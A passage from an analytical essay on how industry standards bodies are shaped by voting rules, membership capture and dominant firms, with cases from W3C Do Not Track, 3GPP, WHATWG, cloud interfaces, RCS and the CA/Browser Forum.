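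On 15 July 2013 the co-chairs, Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, chose the June draft as the basis for further work. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) gives their reasons. Earlier that year the group had discussed five criteria for a good standard, and two of them conflicted, that companies should adopt it and that it should significantly change existing practice. Supporters of the DAA text said that advertisers would widely adopt it and ignore the June draft. The co-chairs replied that under the DAA text the signal would change neither targeting nor collection. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla backed the June draft. The memorandum defends the co-chairs' own decision, but it quotes both sides at length, and Wiley's description of the scores supports its main point.

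The DAA left the group on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), complained that after two years the group had not defined the harm it wanted to prevent or the word "tracking", and accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures. Swire (2013), who had already resigned as co-chair, answered the same day that the DAA's proposals had taken up more of the group's time than any others. He no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support.

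The procedural complaint had some basis. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the advertisers' sharpest critics, had resigned in July partly because the group lacked clear rules for making decisions. But clear rules would mostly have determined which side left. If the advertisers had held a veto, the group would have adopted their text, and a majority vote would have produced one that they had already said they would not follow.

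The group was split over whether to continue. In a poll that ended in October, 22 of 43 respondents voted to go on in some form, Consumer Watchdog reported, but 26 opposed the plan the group's leaders had proposed. Another 66 participants didn't vote, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt*. Some advertising associations stayed on after the DAA left. In June 2014 the DAA asked W3C to stop the work altogether (Associations Now, 2014).

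The group continued for another five years and eventually defined tracking to include collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, and using "data derived from that activity" outside the context it came from. This definition would have covered the interest scores. The compliance document reached the Candidate Recommendation stage in April 2016, but few companies followed it. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because too few sites and browsers had adopted its two documents or planned to. It published both as notes, which carry no endorsement from W3C's members.

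The privacy advocates thus turned down a weak standard that many advertisers said they would follow, and ended up with a stricter one that hardly anyone followed. The DAA's proposal improved on its existing code in some ways. For example, companies would have had to remove some identifying details before using data for market research, where the existing code let them use raw data. In hindsight, users might have been slightly better off with the proposal. But many would have believed that the Do Not Track setting stopped tracking, when it allowed most tracking to continue.

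As Tene and Hughes emphasise, no American law would take effect if the group failed, so the advertisers could stall without penalty. Mayer told them that concessions came when something outside the group made failure more damaging. Privacy advocates softened when Microsoft's default put the talks at risk, and advertisers showed hints of movement when browser makers looked likely to block tracking technically. This is one participant's recollection, but it matches the prediction from the 30-day rule example.

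### Can a weak standard be tightened later?

Defenders of a weak first version usually argue that the committee can strengthen it later, and they are partly right. Firms that have set up a testing team find the second round cheaper, and they learn which of their fears were exaggerated. A published standard also gives critics something specific to attack.

But the five-firm example shows why a standard doesn't tighten by itself. Once the firms have a 5-day standard, they keep it if they reject a 10-day version, and all of them prefer 5 days. Even the 60-day firm has no reason to vote for more, since it already has the benefit of a common standard. For the standard to tighten, something else has to change, such as the cost of testing, the attitude of customers or the threat from a regulator.

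Wi-Fi security did improve. The first Wi-Fi standard, which the IEEE published in 1997, made encryption optional, and its method, called WEP, used a short 40-bit key. American export controls, rather than reluctant members, caused some of this weakness. In 2001 cryptographers showed how an eavesdropper could recover a WEP key from ordinary traffic. The IEEE approved a much stronger replacement in 2004, and from March 2006 the Wi-Fi Alliance, which owns the trademark, required it in every new device it certified. The flaw was public and embarrassing, and it harmed the manufacturers' own customers. The Alliance could also withhold its logo from manufacturers that ignored the change.

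W3C started work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997 and finished it in 2002. P3P let a website publish its privacy policy in a form that a browser could read and compare with the user's preferences. It only asked sites to document their practices and set no limit on what they could collect. Some privacy advocates opposed it because they thought companies would use it as an excuse to delay enforceable privacy rights. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of sites posted bogus policies that got their cookies past the browser's filter. Most users had never heard of P3P, so they had no reason to complain, and W3C never issued a stricter version.

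## How members gain control of a committee

Membership capture is the control of a body's output by one group through fees, seats, votes or staff time. A group that dominates its committee avoids both waiting contests and diluted texts, because no other camp can hold out against it or block stronger wording. The group can finish the standard it wants, on time and in firm language, although the standard may still stall if the firms that lost refuse to adopt it. Capture seldom requires a conspiracy, and the main cause is usually ordinary rules about who pays to attend, whose votes count and who runs the meetings.

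### The price of a seat

The visible cost of membership is dues, which Updegrove (2006), in *Standards Stakeholders*, put at $10,000 to $50,000 for the top tier of a typical consortium and up to $1 million in the most ambitious ones. Members in cheaper tiers can work on the committees. Top-tier members also get a seat on the board, or a place in the small group of members that fills most of its seats. The board decides which standards the consortium will attempt, so a bloc of top-tier companies can keep a project it opposes from reaching a committee.

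Most top-tier members are vendors. Corporate customers care more about whether a standard is good than about whose technology it uses, and usually choose a cheaper tier. Government agencies rarely want a top-tier seat, and regulations forbid some of them to exercise the control that comes with it. Updegrove says the better consortia reserve some board seats for members with smaller budgets, "at least when his advice is heeded".

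Staff time can cost far more than dues. The Third Generation Partnership Project, or 3GPP, has written the standards for 3G, 4G and 5G mobile networks since 1998. *6G* (2024), an overview of next-generation networks, puts its membership at over 850 companies and organisations. A company joins by becoming a member of one of the seven regional standards bodies behind 3GPP, often for a small fee, but to influence the standards it has to send engineers to meeting after meeting. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, collected the records of 825 working-group meetings between 2005 and 2014. They estimated that participants spent 3.45 million hours in them, or about 1,700 years of full-time work, not counting time spent preparing proposals.

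Few members spend on that scale. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) reports that 3GPP had 338 members in 2000, but only 58 firms backed any of the 363 work items (proposals for new features) it started that year. Of the 492 firms that Baron and colleagues found at meetings, 161 had never submitted a document, while nine had submitted 60% of the documents. MacTech's *Strategy Analytics* (2020) reports that 13 companies, out of more than 600 members, wrote over 78% of the papers on 5G. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia led in both submitted and approved documents, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *ABI Research* (2023).

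### Whose votes count

Most bodies vote only when consensus fails, but members bargain with the vote in mind. In a 3GPP working group, anyone present may object to a proposal, and its author then has to revise it with the objector. If several rounds of revision fail, the chair calls a vote, and the proposal needs 71% of the vote to pass. A camp with 30% can therefore block it, much as both camps did in the ultra-wideband dispute.

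The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of the bodies behind 3GPP, uses the same threshold for its own decisions but gives larger companies more votes. Under the rules that ETSI (2026) brought into force on 1 September, a company's votes depend on its group's worldwide turnover from electronic communications, which also determines its fee. Companies with a turnover of up to €135 million get 4 votes, and those above €8 billion get 29. Small and medium-sized enterprises, universities and non-profit user associations get 3 each. If 20 of the largest companies supported a proposal, it would take 79 members with 3 votes each to block it. Four of the largest companies could block a proposal supported by those 79 members.

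Votes at ETSI rise much more slowly than turnover. A company at the top threshold has about 60 times the turnover of one at the bottom threshold but only about seven times the votes. ETSI also counts one vote per corporate group, so a multinational gains no extra votes by enrolling its subsidiaries. Many companies do enrol subsidiaries in standards bodies. When Leiponen removed regional subsidiaries from 3GPP's list of 338 members, 250 were left.

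Companies vote on some matters at ETSI, but national delegations adopt European Standards, with votes weighted from 29 for France or Germany down to 3 for Malta. When the European Commission asks for a standard to support EU law, only the national standards bodies may accept the request and adopt the result. The EU introduced this restriction in 2022, after the Commission complained that some multinationals held more votes at ETSI than the bodies representing everyone else. Company engineers still write most of the drafts, so the change affects adoption more than drafting.

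W3C gives every member one vote. Fees vary with a member's type, size and country, but a large software company has no more votes than a small charity, and companies under common ownership share a single vote. This stops any one firm from buying extra votes, but it does not make the membership representative, since companies have more reason to join than the people who use their products.

The O-RAN Alliance reserves control for mobile operators, who are the equipment makers' customers. Five operators (AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange) founded it in 2018 because they wanted to buy the parts of a radio network from different suppliers and connect them. Only operators may sit on its board. The founders have permanent seats, and other operators hold elected ones. Equipment makers can join as contributors and work on the specifications. They cannot buy strategic power,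 as vendors do in other consortia. This protects the operators against their suppliers, but it still gives one group control, and a vendor that dislikes the alliance's direction has little recourse.

### Chairs and editors

Voting rules matter only for proposals that reach a vote. In 3GPP, the chair of a working group decides which documents a meeting will discuss. Baron and colleagues counted about 300,000 documents from 2005 to 2013, and the groups never got to 15% of them, usually because time ran out. Only 7% were rejected or withdrawn. Proposals therefore fail more often because they are low on the agenda than because a group formally rejects them. According to RCR Wireless' *Analyst Angle*, some chairs give priority to papers that several companies have signed. This is a sensible way to manage an overloaded meeting, but it favours companies with allies.

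The chairs come mostly from the companies with the most at stake. In August 2000, Nokia, Motorola, Ericsson and the NTT group held 21 of the 52 posts of chair or vice-chair on Leiponen's list. In 2025, according to 3GPP, the group that specifies interfaces within the radio network elected a chair from Nokia and vice-chairs from Huawei and Samsung. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told the Senate that Chinese companies' representatives in such posts might steer 5G standards in their employers' favour (quoted in Baron and Kanevskaia, *Competition for SDO leadership positions*).

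Members elect these chairs, and practitioners told Leiponen that they look for technical knowledge and skill in running a meeting fairly. She concludes that this rules out blatant bias, but that a chair can still subtly steer the work to suit their employer. ETSI tries to spread the leadership posts in its General Assembly, which sets its policy. Under its rules, the chair and vice-chairs should not usually share a nationality or a corporate group, and if the chair does not represent users, one of the vice-chairs preferably should.

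Editors have similar influence, because an editor writes down what the group seems to have agreed, and anyone who wants different words has to argue for them.

### The vote on encrypted video

The editors of Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix. EME is a W3C specification that lets a web page play encrypted films through a decryption module, usually proprietary, in the viewer's browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that American copyright law forbids bypassing such encryption, often even for a legitimate purpose. A company could therefore threaten to sue a researcher who found a security flaw in its module. The Foundation wanted W3C's members to promise not to sue in such cases.

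The members could not agree on a promise, and in July 2017 W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved EME without one. The Foundation then gathered enough support to force the first appeal in W3C's history. In September, 108 members voted to publish the specification, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. W3C published it, and the Foundation resigned the same day.

Netflix's vote counted for no more than the Foundation's, so unequal votes cannot explain this result. The make-up of the membership probably matters more. Security researchers and viewers, who would bear the risk, mostly do not belong to W3C, and well over half of the members did not vote. Different voters might still have changed little, because the main browsers already supported EME and would presumably have kept it, as Berners-Lee pointed out in defending his decision. A vote against EME might at most have won the promise not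 to sue, since the companies wanted W3C's endorsement and might have made that concession to get it.

### Gaia-X

In June 2020 the German and French economy ministers presented Gaia-X with 22 founding companies and organisations, half from each country, including the French cloud company Scaleway. Its purpose was to write common rules for cloud services, so that European customers could move their data between providers and depend less on American and Chinese providers.

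Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei soon joined as well. Gaia-X had a practical reason to admit them, since rules that the largest providers ignored would have been of little use to their customers. It reserved its board for companies with European headquarters, but the large providers could join the working groups, and they had far more staff to send than a company like Scaleway. In November 2021 Scaleway announced that it would not renew its membership, complaining that the large providers' presence had distracted the project from its goals.

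It is hard to say whether they captured Gaia-X. Its label for cloud services has three levels, and only the highest requires a provider to have its headquarters in Europe, so American companies can qualify for the others. This looks more like the optional features in the previous section than like a takeover. Scaleway also competed with the companies it complained about and would have gained from rules that excluded them. The limits of the reserved seats are clearer. They guaranteed European companies control of the board, but a project can change direction in its working groups without a board vote.

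### Two safety codes

Members have more to gain from controlling safety codes, because governments often turn them into law. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt. One of the association's expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, and the proposal went to the 1980 annual meeting.

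Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on the recruits' membership, registration and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

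Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed within the association. The association's council replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Indian Head then sued under the antitrust laws. Allied argued that the law protected its conduct as an attempt to influence government, because governments adopt the Code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defence 7 to 2. The Court reasoned that a company may vigorously argue accurate scientific evidence before a nonpartisan body, but risks antitrust liability if it stacks the body with voters who share its commercial interest. The steel companies had a safety argument, that burning plastic could release toxic fumes in tall buildings, but none of their recruits spoke at the meeting to make it.

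A handful of people can gain control of a committee, as *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that most states enforce, and one provision covers devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a smaller company, Hydrolevel, began to sell one with a time delay. In 1971 John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied.

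ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply saying that the device had to cut off the fuel immediately. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code. The Supreme Court held ASME liable, 6 to 3, although ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority thought that liability would push ASME to police its volunteers, since it was in the best position to stop them from misusing its name.

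### Expertise or capture?

The companies that dominate 3GPP can argue that they do most of the work because they know the most. There is some evidence for this. Most of the world's mobile networks use 3GPP's standards, which incompetent appointees could hardly have written. Gupta, an economist at Qualcomm and one of Baron's co-authors, cites a 2008 study by Rysman and Simcoe as evidence that standards bodies are good at identifying important technologies. Many of the silent members also seem to have joined to learn, so a small software firm that never submits a paper may be getting everything it wants from its membership.

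Counting documents cannot settle who controls a committee. Qualcomm (2022) objects that 3GPP's specifications grow through gradual refinement of shared concepts, and that a working group often marks a document as merely "noted" even when it accepts the idea. In the data from Baron and colleagues, the groups approved 27% of documents outright, noted 21% and sent 24% back for revision. Qualcomm has an interest in playing down such counts, which rank other companies first, and two of the three people who compiled this data worked at Qualcomm. But the objection is sound, and it also applies to critics who treat a company's large share of the documents as proof that it has captured the committee.

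Leiponen's work comes closer to separating the two explanations. She studied which characteristics of 122 3GPP members in 2000 were associated with influence in 2001 and 2002. She measured influence by the number of chairs a firm held, its place in the coalitions behind new work items and the success of its requests to change a draft. She focused on the firms' membership in other wireless bodies. Motorola belonged to at least 35 of these in 2002. A company can use them to gather support for a proposal before the rest of 3GPP sees it. Managers at a small operator and a small vendor told her that firms like theirs lacked the resources to follow dozens of these bodies.

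Firms that belonged to more of these bodies had more influence on every measure, even after Leiponen controlled for their size, patents, industry and private alliances. She estimates that each additional membership was associated with about 25% more chair positions. Size alone mostly made no difference. Patents had no clear effect on chair positions or change requests, which suggests that influence didn't come from expertise alone. Japanese firms also had more influence than their size and patents would predict. Leiponen tentatively suggests that European companies needed them as allies against a rival American standard.

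Network operators, which buy the equipment, held about five times as many 3GPP chairs as otherwise similar firms, which counts against the idea that vendors had captured the organization.

As Leiponen acknowledges, the study can't rule out that some companies simply have better standards engineers, who both join more consortia and win more arguments. She then used panel data, which follow the same firms over time, in *Competing through cooperation* (2006; a version appeared in *Management Science* in 2008). Taking part in outside consortia was again associated with more contributions to new specifications, and firms that had become central in the committees could then shape the results further through change requests. Bar and Leiponen (2014) studied 44 firms in 3GPP and found that they chose committees partly to improve their position in the network of cooperating companies. Consortia may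 still help because members improve their proposals there, in which case their influence would again come from competence.

A better test would compare proposals of similar quality from different sponsors. Weiss and Sirbu tried something like this in a 1990 survey of practitioners, which Leiponen summarises. Proposals were more likely to succeed when the firms behind them were larger and submitted more technical contributions, but technical superiority made no detectable difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey presumably measured quality by the respondents' own opinions and it predates 3GPP.

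The conduit case is easier to judge because an expert panel had approved the plastic tubing, and few of the people who voted it down had the documents needed to follow the debate. Researchers have found no case this clear in 3GPP. Its dominant members also have more to lose from a bad decision, since they have to sell equipment that meets the standard to operators who helped write it. The steel companies stood to lose nothing by keeping a competing product out of the Code.

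## What happens when dominant firms stay out or leave

The steel companies had to win the vote because states and cities adopt the National Electrical Code as law. But most consortium standards are voluntary and, as Farrell and Simcoe point out, firms don't commit in advance to follow a committee's decision. A firm with enough customers therefore doesn't need to win the vote. It can abstain, publish its own interface, found another group, or take its proposal to a more lenient body.

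### Whose adoption counts

Suppose five firms sell a similar service. A has 50% of the customers, B has 20%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. Each firm will adopt and keep a shared interface only while the other firms using it have at least 40% of the customers. Below that, the interface isn't worth the engineering work.

B, C, D and E vote for a standard and A votes against, so it passes. Even if all four adopt it on the same day, B drops out because the other three have only 30% of the customers between them. C then leaves because D and E have only 15%, and D and E have no reason to go on. If A instead publishes an interface without consulting anyone, the other four copy it because half of the customers already use it.

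A standard needs the firms whose adoption leads others to adopt it. Here A is the only such firm, although it has just one vote in five. Objections to AI coordination from companies the size of Meta and Nvidia could matter for the same reason. If the five firms' shares were instead 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the four smaller firms could manage without A, because even B, the largest of them, would have partners with a combined 45%. They would still have to move together, which a committee can help them do.

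A dominant firm often has good reason to stay out. Farrell and Simcoe distinguish horizontal compatibility, which lets customers take their programs and data to a rival's system, from vertical compatibility, which lets outsiders make products that attach to a system. A dominant firm usually likes some vertical compatibility, because add-ons make its system more attractive. Horizontal compatibility makes it easier for customers to leave, so smaller firms want it more than the dominant firm does.

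### Browser makers and HTML

By 2004 W3C was planning to replace HTML with XHTML, a stricter relative based on the XML document format. That June, about 60 people attended a W3C workshop on web applications in San Jose. The browser makers Opera and Mozilla proposed extending HTML in ways that would keep existing pages working. The idea lost two straw polls with slightly different wording, by 11 to 8 and 14 to 8 (W3C 2004). A plan to combine W3C's existing formats for mobile phones won by 19 to 0. The polls were not binding, but W3C announced that it did not intend to put resources into extending HTML.

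Ian Hickson, who presented Opera's case, wrote afterwards that every browser maker in the room favoured some version of the proposal, but the other members easily outnumbered them. He also wrote that the only sustained applause of the first day came when someone suggested dropping HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the plans. His account is one of three in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*.

That Friday, Hickson announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), a loose collaboration of browser makers and other interested people. The group would write specifications for Safari, Mozilla and Opera, and it promised in its *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004) to submit the results to a standards organisation. The founders expected to bypass W3C only temporarily.

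They were not dominant. Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market, and Microsoft did not join them. Their plan worked anyway because it needed very little from Microsoft. Brendan Eich of Mozilla wanted small improvements to HTML, with "compatibility shims provided for IE", which are scripts that imitate a new feature in a browser that lacks it. A website could then use the feature without losing most of its visitors. In the five-firm example, a shim lowers the 40% threshold to almost nothing. XHTML 2, W3C's next version of HTML, offered no gradual route, and by October 2006 no major browser had implemented it, according to a history of HTML published by O'Reilly. That month Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's founder, conceded that HTML had to evolve incrementally and said W3C would work with the WHATWG. In 2007 W3C took the group's text as the starting point for HTML5.

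A 2009 dispute over video formats made the browser makers' power explicit. Apple would not support the format that the draft required, and Hickson, by then the editor, removed the requirement. Sam Ruby, a co-chair of W3C's HTML group, objected that Apple had no veto, since HTML5 needed only two complete implementations and Mozilla, Google and Opera could supply those. Hickson (2009) replied that if the group ignored Apple, fairness would require it to ignore Mozilla over the next feature, then Google, then Microsoft, until two obscure browsers met the formal test and the specification described nothing that people used. He wrote that no process gave the browser makers a veto, but they had one because they decided what to implement. He cited XHTML 2 as a specification whose authors forgot this. W3C's rule of two implementations served WebAuthn well, but meeting it shows only that engineers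 can build a specification, not that the companies with the users will implement it.

A website benefits from a new feature only if its visitors' browsers support it, and few people choose a browser because it follows standards. W3C members that make servers or publish documents can therefore argue for a feature, but they depend on browser makers to deliver it to users.

For several years both groups published versions of HTML, and W3C's had little influence on browsers. When W3C tried to advance its own version of the DOM, the interface through which scripts change a page, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all filed formal objections, Lifehacker Australia reported. Under an agreement that W3C (2019) signed with the WHATWG on 28 May 2019, HTML and the DOM "shall be developed principally in the WHATWG". W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1, but it can still endorse the WHATWG's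 periodic drafts as Recommendations, or decline to. If a dispute survives every stage of negotiation, W3C may publish its own version with differences, and the WHATWG may then end the agreement. W3C's threat to publish separately is weak because browsers were little influenced by the separate version it had published for years.

By then the WHATWG had written the browser makers' power into its rules. *Further working mode changes*, from December 2017, describes a Steering Group with members from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the companies behind the four main browser engines. Another company can join if its engine wins significant market share. Anyone may contribute for free, and an editor judges whether a proposal has support from several implementers. People who disagree can appeal to the Steering Group. The browser makers lost in 2004 under the W3C's system of one vote per member,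 but under the WHATWG's rules it would be hard for anyone but another browser maker to overrule them.

### Cloud computing

By 2009 companies could rent computers and storage over the internet, mostly from Amazon. Each provider had its own interface, the set of commands that a customer's software uses to start a machine or save a file. Customers who wanted to switch providers often had to rewrite that software.

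On 30 March 2009, IBM and several dozen other organisations published the *Open Cloud Manifesto* (2009). It did not propose a standard, but its six principles included requirements that providers adopt existing standards where appropriate and not use their market position to lock customers in. The dominant providers did not sign. *The Open Cloud Manifesto Debuts* (Taft, 2009) lists Sun, Cisco, VMware and Rackspace among the supporters and notes the absence of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce.

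A few days earlier, Microsoft had complained in *Moving Toward an Open Process on Cloud Computing Interoperability* that someone had shown it a secret copy and told it to sign "as is". It also argued that setting standards in such a young market would hamper innovation. The complaint about secrecy was fair. The Cloud Computing Interoperability Forum, one of whose organisers had helped write the manifesto, endorsed its contents but refused to sign for similar reasons, Silicon UK reported. The supporters had their own motives too. An observer at one of the holdouts told Taft that the supporters were behind and were "using standards to slow things down until they can catch up".

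The Open Grid Forum, which had its roots in scientific computing, wrote the Open Cloud Computing Interface (OCCI). The Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF), an industry consortium, wrote the Cloud Infrastructure Management Interface (CIMI). When CIMI launched in 2012, the DMTF's chairman expected a variety of cloud providers to adopt it (HPCwire, 2012). Three years later ISO and the IEC published CIMI as an international standard, and the DMTF expected this to speed up adoption (TMCNet, *DMTF Announces Adoption of Cloud Management Standard by ISO and IEC*, 2015).

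The endorsement made little difference. *Defining Cross-Cloud Systems* (2016) reports that CIMI, OCCI and similar standards had yet to win wide adoption. Amazon and Microsoft did not use them, and the paper suggests that they probably saw such standards as an easy way for customers to leave. This is a guess about motive, though it fits what both companies stood to lose. *A Cloud Computing Survey* (2013) instead says that so many bodies had proposed standards that none could become universal. The two explanations are compatible, because if a large provider had picked one of the candidates, the others would have mattered much less.

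Meanwhile other firms copied Amazon. *Research Agenda in Cloud Technologies* (2010) described EC2, the interface for renting Amazon's computers, as quickly becoming a de facto standard through an open-source copy called Eucalyptus, although only a few other providers used the interface. This was too optimistic, and the copies never fully matched EC2. Amazon's storage interface, S3, did much better. Since Amazon launched the service in 2006, Google, Cloudflare, Backblaze and the open-source projects Ceph and MinIO have all built storage that accepts S3 commands, though Microsoft has kept its own interface. S3 was probably easier to copy because storage needs only a few basic operations, such as saving, fetching and deleting a file. Storage also had a formal standard, the Cloud Data Management Interface, but the 2016 paper listed it among the standards that had failed to catch on.

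Customers got a common storage interface sooner than any committee would have produced one, and programs written for Amazon's storage service can often use a cheaper one after the customer changes the address and password. Customers got much less standardization for renting and managing machines, so they still write separate code for each large provider or pay for software that hides the differences.

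### Two projects of the phone companies

In February 2010, 24 mobile operators with a combined total of about three billion customers announced the Wholesale Applications Community. It was meant to let developers write an application once, using web technology, and sell it through any member's store on many kinds of phone. The operators were worried about Apple and Google, which had opened application stores in 2008 and did not join the group.

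The operators' three billion customers were a share of the wrong market, although the number looks more than large enough to satisfy any threshold. Developers cared about which phones could run their software and where people bought it. The operators sold the connection, while Apple and Google controlled the operating systems on the phones whose owners bought the most applications. Apple's store already had over 100,000 applications when the operators made their announcement. The community closed in July 2012. Its technology went to the software company Apigee, and the operators' trade association, the GSMA, took over the remaining work.

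Operators and equipment makers started Rich Communication Services (RCS) in 2007 as a successor to text messaging, with group chat, large pictures and delivery notices. The GSMA took it on the following year. Some European operators launched it in 2012 under the name Joyn, with little success. Each operator had to upgrade its network and connect it to the others, and each phone needed suitable software. Users gained almost nothing until their friends on other networks had it too. WhatsApp, founded in 2009, only required people to install an app. The operators were also still earning money from ordinary text messages, which probably made replacing them less urgent.

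Google had no messaging service to rival Apple's iMessage, so it had a reason to make RCS succeed. In 2015 it bought Jibe Mobile, which ran RCS systems for operators. In 2019 it began offering RCS from its own servers to Android users whose operators had not provided it. The operators' standard thus spread when a company that controlled the phone's software stopped waiting for operators to deploy it.

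Apple held out longer against RCS. Messages between iPhones and Android phones went as plain texts or low-quality picture messages, which gave families a reason to buy only iPhones. Emails disclosed in Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple show that an Apple executive opposed offering iMessage on Android because it would remove an obstacle to iPhone families giving their children Android phones. When a man complained at a conference in 2022 that he couldn't send his mother certain videos, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told him to buy her an iPhone. Apple announced in November 2023 that it would support RCS, and added it in iOS 18 in September 2024. Pressure from regulators in Europe and China may have contributed to the decision.

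For most of the seventeen-year delay, people who wanted better messages between different phones used WhatsApp or something like it. iPhone and Android users now get clearer pictures and working group chats when they message each other, without installing anything. Google encrypted RCS messages between Android phones so that it could not read them, but the GSMA did not publish a common method for doing this until March 2025. The operators also lost much of the control that had been the point of the project, because many now rely on Google's servers.

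### A leader's standard and its owner

XHTML 2, CIMI and the operators' application platform stalled, but users got HTML and S3 in the first two cases and already had something that worked in the third. Standards from a single firm are fairly common. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that individual companies set 20% of the 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop, consortia 44% and formal bodies 36%.

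A leader can act quickly because it has nobody to wait for, and it bears much of the loss from a bad choice. It also has an incentive to publish good interfaces, since better add-ons make its product worth more. Farrell and Simcoe discuss this argument and some exceptions, such as when independent add-ons would strengthen a competing platform. A leader's motives are hard to establish even afterwards. Some economists cite Intel's sharing of USB as a case of a leader promoting add-ons for everyone's benefit. Others argue that Intel published one side of the USB 2.0 connection and delayed information about the other, which gave it a head start over rival chip makers.

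The larger risk is that the owner changes the interface later. In January 2025 Amazon updated the software kits that developers use with S3 to add a new kind of checksum (a number for detecting damaged files) to uploads by default. Uploads to several services that had copied S3's interface failed until those services caught up or their customers switched the checksum off. Amazon had a sound technical reason for the change and no duty to consult the rivals that had built their products on its interface.

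The browser makers are doing something similar with XSLT, a W3C language from 1999 for turning XML data into readable pages. W3C published version 3.0 in 2017, but browsers still supported only version 1.0. *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* (Freed and Röttsches, 2025) announced that Chrome would drop XSLT in version 155, scheduled for 17 November 2026, and that Firefox and Safari's engine had similar plans. Few websites use XSLT, and Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* calls the removal a big win for security because it gets rid of highly vulnerable code.

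Saxonica's *Removing XSLT from the browser* (2025) replies that many developers would use XSLT in browsers that supported modern versions. Saxonica sells XSLT software, but the point is a good one, because browser makers' neglect partly caused the low usage that makes removal easy. A draft warning for the WHATWG's DOM standard, which Freed (2026) reviewed in August, tells web developers to avoid XSLT and says its implementation in browsers "has fallen decades behind". The process was at least public. As *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) points out, Mason Freed of Google raised the question on the WHATWG's open issue tracker and supplied code that sites could use to keep their pages working. Site owners could object there, but they had no vote. Because the Steering Group has four companies, no single one can rewrite HTML as freely as Amazon can rewrite S3. But that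 check has weakened since Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Google's engine in 2020.

Whether a firm can copy another's interfaces also depends on the law. Oracle, which bought Sun, sued Google for copying Java's interfaces into Android, and the case lasted more than ten years before the Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. Few start-ups could have afforded such a long lawsuit.

Leaders do sometimes give up control, because other firms hesitate to build on an interface whose owner may raise the price later. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Xerox used a standards body to give Ethernet away. In cloud computing, Google was well behind Amazon when it gave Kubernetes, its software for running programs across many machines, to a new foundation in 2015. Many customers adopted it, and a large number of them ran it on machines rented from Amazon. Amazon had a competing product, but in 2017 it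 joined the foundation and announced a Kubernetes service.

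## Standards enforced by a gatekeeper in the market

A dominant firm can ignore a committee's standard, and it can also force a standard on other companies if it controls something they can't do without, such as the browser that displays their websites or the network that carries their payments. Such a firm is a gatekeeper because it can shut non-compliant companies out of the market, a penalty that most consortia lack.

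### Certificates and the companies that issue them

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the certificate only if the signature leads back to an issuer in its root store, a list of the issuers it trusts. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain a root store.

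By default, any trusted issuer can sign a certificate for any website, so an issuer that checks applicants badly endangers people who have never heard of it, while its own customers barely notice. A shop wants a cheap, quick certificate and gains little from choosing a careful issuer, because an impostor can get a certificate for the shop's website from a careless one. The rules for issuers are therefore mostly safety requirements, and issuers left to themselves would probably agree on weak ones.

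The CA/Browser Forum, which began in 2005, writes these rules. Its main document, the Baseline Requirements, took effect in 2012. Under its *Bylaws*, issuers and browser makers vote separately. A ballot needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and half plus one of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. If 30 issuers and four browser makers vote, 11 issuers or two browser makers can block a proposal. Website owners can join the discussions but have no vote.

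The Forum's bylaws disclaim any "regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Browser makers enforce its standards. To stay in a root store, an issuer has to follow the Baseline Requirements and pass an outside audit every year. If a browser maker removes an issuer, that browser's users see a warning instead of the page when they visit sites that use the issuer's certificates. Suppose a shop earns $1 million a year online, 18% of it through one browser. Staying with an issuer that this browser has dropped would risk up to $180,000 a year, while a new certificate would cost a few hundred dollars at most. One major browser can therefore take away nearly all of an issuer's customers by removing it.

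An issuer can also lose its vote if browsers stop trusting it. Under its earlier bylaws, the CA/Browser Forum (2018) could suspend an issuer if its audit had lapsed or no browser member accepted its certificates. A later motion (CA/Browser Forum, 2020) specified that a browser member must trust the issuer in the browser's latest software. Browser makers therefore have a say in which issuers can vote.

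### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

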